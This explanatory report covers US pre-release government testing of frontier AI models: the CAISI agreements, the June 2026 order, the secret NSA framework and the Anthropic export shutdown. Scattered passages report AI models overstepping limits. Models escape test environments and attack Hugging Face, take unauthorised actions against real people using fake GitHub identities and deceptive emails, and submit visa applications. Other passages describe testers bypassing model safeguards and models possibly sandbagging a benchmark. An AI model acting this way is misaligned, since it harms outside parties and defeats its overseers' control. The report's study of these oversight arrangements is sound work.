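The US government gets early access to frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, through two voluntary arrangements. The older one is a set of agreements between developers and a testing office in the Commerce Department. The newer one, which the White House completed in August 2026, focuses on how well the models can hack into computers and gives the NSA a central role.

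### The first agreements

The testing office opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the administration also shifted its attention from safety research to standards and national security.

In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

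The early agreements led to some detailed public reports. In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. The American testers tried o1 on 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 18, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14. The four-task gap could be partly luck, and readers could judge that because the report gave the number of tasks and both scores.

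### Three more developers join

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to The Next Web, Mythos led the government to extend its testing. Until then, the office had agreements with only two companies.

On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, reassess them afterward, and do joint research with the developers. They also allow testing in classified facilities, where evaluators can use secret information on subjects such as foreign hackers' methods.

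CAISI can't force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. The Next Web describes the agreements as voluntary and says a company can leave them at any time. It also points out that a developer could find a dangerous ability in its own model, keep the model from CAISI and legally release it anyway. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, while the companies whose models it tests employ tens of thousands of researchers.

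### The order of June 2026

Some officials wanted a more formal system, which they publicly compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The White House chose something much weaker. A draft executive order in May would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

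On June 2 he signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, without a ceremony (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's hacking ability and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered models. They were to consult NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

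Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get it before the public does. News reports usually describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before public release, but it could start earlier than that. If a developer planned to give a model to these partners on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government's access could start on August 2, 60 days before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only a week would still be within the order's terms.

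The order gives the government no power to block a launch. Its section on frontier models cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. But another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The government used one of these powers, export control, against two Anthropic models the same month.

The order requires suitable protection for developers' intellectual property and confidential information, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked details of a model, the developer could sue only under a separate agreement or another law.

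### The framework that nobody can read

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials presented it to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

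Even the companies at the August meeting could not take away, scan or photograph the final document. They had earlier sent back edits to a draft, according to a September story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to join an arrangement they had never seen, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had raised before the meeting.

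Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who described it to reporters. The fullest accounts are *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), and Axios' August story *Scoop* (2026). The table compares these accounts with the text of the order.

| | Order of June 2 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
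| Models covered | Those above a threshold of hacking ability | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk (Nolan) |
| Period of access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days before release (Nolan) |
| Version | Not specified | As close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan) |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies (Axios) |
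| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access (Axios) |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt for now (Mitchell) |

The reported description of a covered model is vague. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The order's threshold is presumably more exact, but it comes from the classified benchmark.

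The exemption for open-weight models is a large gap. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone can download and alter the models. Nobody can recall the copies, which makes a check before release especially valuable. Officials told the companies that they might include open models later. But a voluntary arrangement with American developers would still do little about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those.

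Reviewing an almost finished model lets the government test something very close to what the public will use, whereas an early version might behave quite differently. But if the reviewers find a serious problem, the developer has at most a few weeks to fix it before the planned launch.

A review that starts shortly before release cannot prevent harm that a model might cause during earlier testing inside the company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell. The reported limits on employees' access might reduce the risk for a few weeks. Nolan took them to apply to the developer's own staff, though Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. The final framework had no process for companies to publicly report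 incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Attempts to get the text

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that outside observers had therefore expected to see the framework's details. The officials' defenders cited national security and said the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

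Chilson's distinction is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. Publishing how long a review lasts or which agencies take part would cause neither problem.

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on September 1 it sued. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials now decide which developers may launch their models and who gets to use them. A White House official responded that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

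The government first responded to the lawsuit by releasing 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, declined to produce the main documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

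The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government withheld it partly on national security grounds. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds by November 6, and the framework was still unpublished three months after it was completed.

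### One model's path through a review

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a closed model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the June order, the developer starts the process by asking the government whether the model is covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting CISA and White House officials. The government can share its assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so the developer might learn that its model is over the threshold but not by how much or which tests it passed.

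The developer of a covered model can offer the government access for up to 30 days. If the developer also has an agreement with CAISI, CAISI may test the model too. It isn't clear how the two arrangements fit together, although Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's testing, and they also give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

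Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that testers can learn what the model can do without them. These safeguards can include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. For example, the public version of a model might refuse 95 of 100 hacking tasks and fail the other five. The model could be bad at hacking, or it could be very good at it but have effective safeguards. If a version without safeguards then solves 60 of the tasks, the testers know that the public depends on those safeguards continuing to work.

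This method has its own risks. In July 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important hacking safeguards turned off and internet access. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Its researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had gone beyond the test environment to real targets, but they were building new network controls and live monitoring to catch such actions sooner.

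The June order concerns only hacking ability. According to The Next Web, CAISI looks at a wider range of dangers, including the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or act on its own in ways that are hard to control. CAISI could therefore be interested in a model that the June order doesn't cover because of the information the model can provide about viruses.

While the government reviews a model, it can also work with the developer to choose trusted partners to get early access. This is meant to let organisations that run essential services, such as banks and power companies, use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals can use it against them. The order separately told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, to check reported software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

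The withheld records include 28 messages, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. So developers apparently propose some of their own customers, and officials decide which of them get early access.

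The first message is dated June 25, about five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing partners while still writing the rules. The last is dated September 17. The messages average one every three days, but the list doesn't include the number of models or companies involved. The messages are some evidence for Protect Democracy's claim that officials are choosing which customers get access, but not that officials can decide which models a company may release to the public.

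Nobody outside the US government knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer could affect Britain, whose institute depends on early access for its own tests.

After the review, the developer decides whether and when to launch. The June order does not require it to fix problems the reviewers find or to tell anyone about them.

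### What does the NSA do?

The NSA has more influence over this review than it had over cryptographers' papers. In the 1980s it could read what authors chose to send and ask for changes. Now it also helps write the test that determines which models the government asks to see, and its director makes the final decision about each one.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticised this arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the government checks its work. The federation suggested using independent assessors with security clearances. Its worry is reasonable because benchmarks often have flaws that their designers miss. For example, if the solutions to some hacking tasks are available online, a model might pass by remembering them and look more capable than it is. Outside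 researchers regularly catch such flaws in public benchmarks, but they can't examine a secret one.

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing. Taken literally, "all" would include not only the closed American models that the framework reportedly covers, but also open-weight models, which the NSA can download, and models from companies that have never agreed to cooperate.

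The NSA also has its own use for models that are good at hacking. The Next Web reported in May that the agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The same model can help with both of the NSA's missions. If it finds an unknown flaw in a popular operating system, the agency can tell the manufacturer, which protects American users, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. A similar conflict divided the agency over the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s.

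Developers therefore have good reason to care what the NSA may do with a model after testing it. The June order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives. But the public can't see what limits the framework sets, or whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during the 30 days.

### What has testing achieved?

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Like the NSA's counts of reviewed papers, the total is hard to interpret, because NIST did not report how many evaluations found a problem or led a developer to change something. The total may also include tests of released models, which the agreements also cover.

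The most useful evidence comes from two accounts developers published in September 2025. OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

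OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made these flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI's testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to technical changes.

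Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of the filters that protected its Claude models, and to models without those filters. The testers found ways around the protections, including a general method of disguising harmful conversations so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic decided that a simple patch would not be enough and redesigned that part of its safeguards.

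These cases are good evidence that government testers can find things developers miss. The OpenAI case is especially persuasive because the company's engineers had seen the flaws and misjudged them. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since CAISI attacked a product that customers were already using. Both companies also chose what to publish, and they had little reason to write about a test that found nothing or a warning they ignored. So we can't tell from the two accounts how often a review leads to a fix.

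### The halt to public reports

CAISI could have filled some of that gap by publishing its own results, but in June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that the halt would last while the government put Trump's order into effect. Companies would keep submitting models, but most of the results would stay inside the government.

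The Standing also said that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. That is probably a misreading of NIST's announcement, which gave the number of evaluations CAISI had completed, including some of unreleased models. The public had therefore seen only part of CAISI's work even before June.

It is not obvious when the halt should end. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the order also requires them to maintain the secret benchmark, a task with no end date.

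The government has reviewed several important models since the order. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. If the reviewers found nothing wrong with a model, outsiders can't tell whether it was safe or the tests were too easy. Outsiders also don't know whether companies fixed any flaws the reviewers found before launching the models.

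The developers could publish the findings themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But the June order makes the government's access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether those requirements also apply to the developers.

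## Can an AI company refuse?

A company can legally refuse to show the US government a model before release. The June 2026 order does not require companies to take part, and other laws provide at best a weak basis for requiring it. But refusing a government request can harm a company's business. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which had reportedly refused to withdraw a model it had already released. Two of the company's models went offline worldwide for 19 days.

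### What can the government order?

In May 2026, while the White House was considering a review system, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) asked which law could make one compulsory. The president needs such a law because an executive order can impose new duties only under powers Congress has already granted (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

The best candidate for a law that could make a company hand over a model was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry to meet defence needs. President Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order that Trump later rescinded. One part of the act makes companies give priority to defence contracts, another funds the production of critical goods, and a third lets officials collect information from companies, usually by inspecting their records for weak points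 in supply chains. Ball and Frazier thought that none of these parts suited an order to hand over a model. They dismissed the Communications Act of 1934 and the main economic sanctions law more quickly.

Their argument is persuasive against routine compulsory testing, though they called the Defense Production Act an unlikely basis for it, not an impossible one. They did not discuss export controls, which the government used five weeks later. Export law can let officials stop a company from offering a model, even though it may not let them demand one for testing.

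Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies need a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private letter. These "is informed" letters take effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

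Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used these grounds to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality.

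Using a model over the internet is also probably not an export. When a programmer in Toronto asks Anthropic's Fable 5 to check some code, her question goes to the company's computers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights never leave. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

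The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of an ordinary program does not count as an export, even though programmers can laboriously recover the source code from it.

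*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) still found the government's authority "plausible". Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer containing working attack code might be covered. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves, not for particular answers. The government's case was probably strongest for foreign employees who worked with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers.

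The government also has power as a buyer. It can set terms for companies that want its contracts, and the Pentagon can designate a supplier as a security risk, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026.

### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

A company might argue that releasing a model is speech. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s offer some support, but their argument that programmers use source code to share ideas is hard to apply to weights, which nobody reads for ideas. The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger because they are ordinary text.

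Export rules also exempt software that is already in wide circulation, which the Harvard essay described as a plausible defence for Anthropic. This exemption would probably be more useful to developers of open-weight models, much as Gilmore relied on the one for published papers. Sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials", and a customer who sued over the Anthropic order argued that Fable and its answers qualified. But export law has no direct equivalent.

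In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) worried more about what officials could demand in return for allowing a model's release. They might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy. In China, a requirement to register algorithms grew into a system where regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. A similar shift in the United States is only a forecast, but the secrecy of the August framework makes it hard to rule out.

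If courts treated models as speech, a compulsory version of the current review would be vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would probably fall short of the precise guidelines and safeguards that the Justice Department had in mind in 1978. Developers can't see the current guidelines in full, and De Mooy found no published way to challenge a decision.

### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The dispute was not about testing before release.

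Anthropic challenged the government's designations in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

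In the appeals case, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since developers can update the models they run. The California ruling gives companies some protection when the government punishes them for what they say, but the court did not decide whether a model is speech.

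### The 19-day shutdown

The June shutdown also concerned models that customers were already using. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein relates, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Bove cites a similar Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

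The Commerce letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the order but thought it was unjustified. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Sacks described the same bypass as making a cyber weapon usable. The letter gave no details that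 would help settle the disagreement.

Testing before release had not protected Anthropic. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had also warned at launch that people would probably find narrow ways around them, so the discovery of one should not have surprised the reviewers.

The White House had chosen voluntary review only ten days before the letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the White House for turning instead to export control, "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had."

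On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, apparently before any court had ruled on them, and Anthropic restored full access on July 1, according to its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). De Mooy counts 19 days until the models returned.

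Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had also made four commitments to the government, and GovCon Wire lists expanded access to models before release first. The company promised dedicated research teams and planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is.

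The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* described the conditions as reading like "the price of getting back online." Anthropic had already been giving government testers early access since 2024, before the shutdown, but the shutdown probably helped the government get more cooperation. There is still no public example of what happens to a company that refuses a pre-release test.

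### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government's dealings with OpenAI that month did concern an unreleased model, but officials made a request instead of issuing an order. On June 26 OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who was taking part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and that the officials had asked it to start with a limited release. The document mentions no legal power behind the request.

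OpenAI did not want limited access to become "the long-term default", because it kept the models from users and cyber defenders who needed them. It agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." That suggests OpenAI expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced the best models of Anthropic, its main rival, offline. Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5 a few hours after OpenAI's statement, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

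De Mooy thought the companies had probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI never said it feared an export order, so De Mooy's view is an inference, but the timing and OpenAI's explanation support it.

The restriction lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime (*OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). If it had not, the main benefits were probably extra testing and time for the partners to fix their own software before the public release.

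*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But officials control much of a model's release while only cleared partners can use it. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at about 100 and found no published criteria for selecting them.

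### The dispute over Britain's access

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before Politico's story.

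*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. That concern is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in those systems, but the delay gives Britain's testers less time to find problems that the Americans miss.

A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." If so, the policy still allowed UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, though American testers may have gone first.

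The reports describe a request and cite no legal basis for it. Neither company told Kelly what it had done. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request had lasted at least 17 days. The White House did not immediately explain the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Britain, the companies or someone else persuaded it.

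The administration took a harder line on security incidents. On October 9 a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said AI companies had to report and fix incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the events of June, a company could not assume the warning was empty.

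### Why companies might want to cooperate

Companies can get practical help from government testers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Early testing can also protect people who never use the model. UK AISI found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network with some reliability, a job that would take a person about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier suggested that CAISI test such models two or three weeks before release and pass any warning to CISA. If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was imminent, the agency could use an emergency fund to help local governments and businesses find weaknesses in their systems.

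A company may also want protection from political blame. Ball and Frazier imagined a developer releasing a powerful hacking model just before an election and then being blamed for a disputed result. The developer could defend itself much better if federal testers had already examined the model. Ball and Frazier also thought voluntary testing was developers' best chance of avoiding a compulsory system.

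Some developers want the government to have legal power to stop a release. A few days before the June 12 letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the idea on the day of the shutdown, asking for a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company objected to how the government had used its power.

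Such a law would reduce a developer's freedom to refuse, but it could also limit officials. De Mooy proposed a fixed time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure because they have no standard process for handling security problems in models.

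Officials describe the process as cooperation. After the partial return of Mythos 5, a Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that "we have worked diligently" to protect security while keeping America ahead in AI. Anthropic called the order a probable misunderstanding and later said it hoped the collaboration would lead to rules for the whole industry. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that open conflict with the administration could hinder the sale. Its friendly statements are therefore weak evidence that it was happy with the outcome.

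### Does the government have more leverage than it had over cryptographers?

The US government has much more leverage over AI companies than it had over cryptographers, mainly because it can interrupt their business almost immediately. In 1977 the threat of prosecution under the export rules did not stop Hellman from presenting the disputed papers. In 2026 an export letter led Anthropic to withdraw a product that the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

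Nobody could recall Merkle's leaked paper, but a closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut off every user. This made the June order very effective. It would have worked much less well against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The order was legally doubtful, however, because export rules were written for transfers of an identifiable item, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, and not for a service that anyone can use at any time.

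The secrecy orders of 1978 are the closest precedent, since the government sent them to particular inventors without warning. Davida waited about two months to be released from his order, and the Seattle inventors waited about six. Anthropic waited 18 days, perhaps partly because a long shutdown would have hurt the government too. Rozenshtein thought it could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which the administration wanted to keep ahead of China's.

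The government could put more financial pressure on academics than on a company like Anthropic. Adleman had to accept strict conditions to get his federal grant, and researchers like him had few other sources of funding. Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, but investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it took the Pentagon to court instead of giving in. Xerox, by contrast, complied with a request, whatever its reasons.

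Export control is therefore the government's strongest means of pressuring developers of closed models, even though a court might have overturned the June order if it had lasted longer. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules took eight years, while a developer whose main product was offline could lose many of its customers to competitors within weeks.

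## What did AI companies do when their models found flaws in cryptography?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide, as cryptographers did in the 1980s, whether to publish results that could weaken other people's codes. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on a type of cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, which included a new attack on it. On December 5 the two companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. They had told the US government first, and they kept the details secret.

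In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two attacks that the company's researchers found with the Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

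### The lattice papers

A large quantum computer could factor the products of primes used in RSA far faster than an ordinary computer can. Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems, which researchers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer. Many of these problems involve lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding certain points is easy only with a secret key. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices.

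On November 16, two weeks before publication, Anthropic sent its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a new panel of 21 experts. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publication. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day the papers came out.

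The new attack needs a quantum computer and works on "structured" lattices, which are more efficient than other lattices but may give attackers more to exploit. As the structured parts get larger, the computation the attack needs grows more slowly than experts had expected. As a simplified example, if an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps, the same change raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

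The attack needs far more computation than that formula suggests. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of NIST's two standards. Older attacks need much less computing power, and even those are far from practical. The new attack's advantage appears as *n* grows, but NIST's standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts of the same size. However, the panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

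Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. It urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

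### The weaknesses the companies kept secret

The public learned of the other findings on December 2. The NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems, which include the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, publicly supported a faster move.

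Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed," but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when."

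The companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government waited before warning the public. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October. The report attributes the pause to a request from the NSA. If the agency made that request because of the findings, it knew about them at least a month before its public warning.

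### What could outside experts check?

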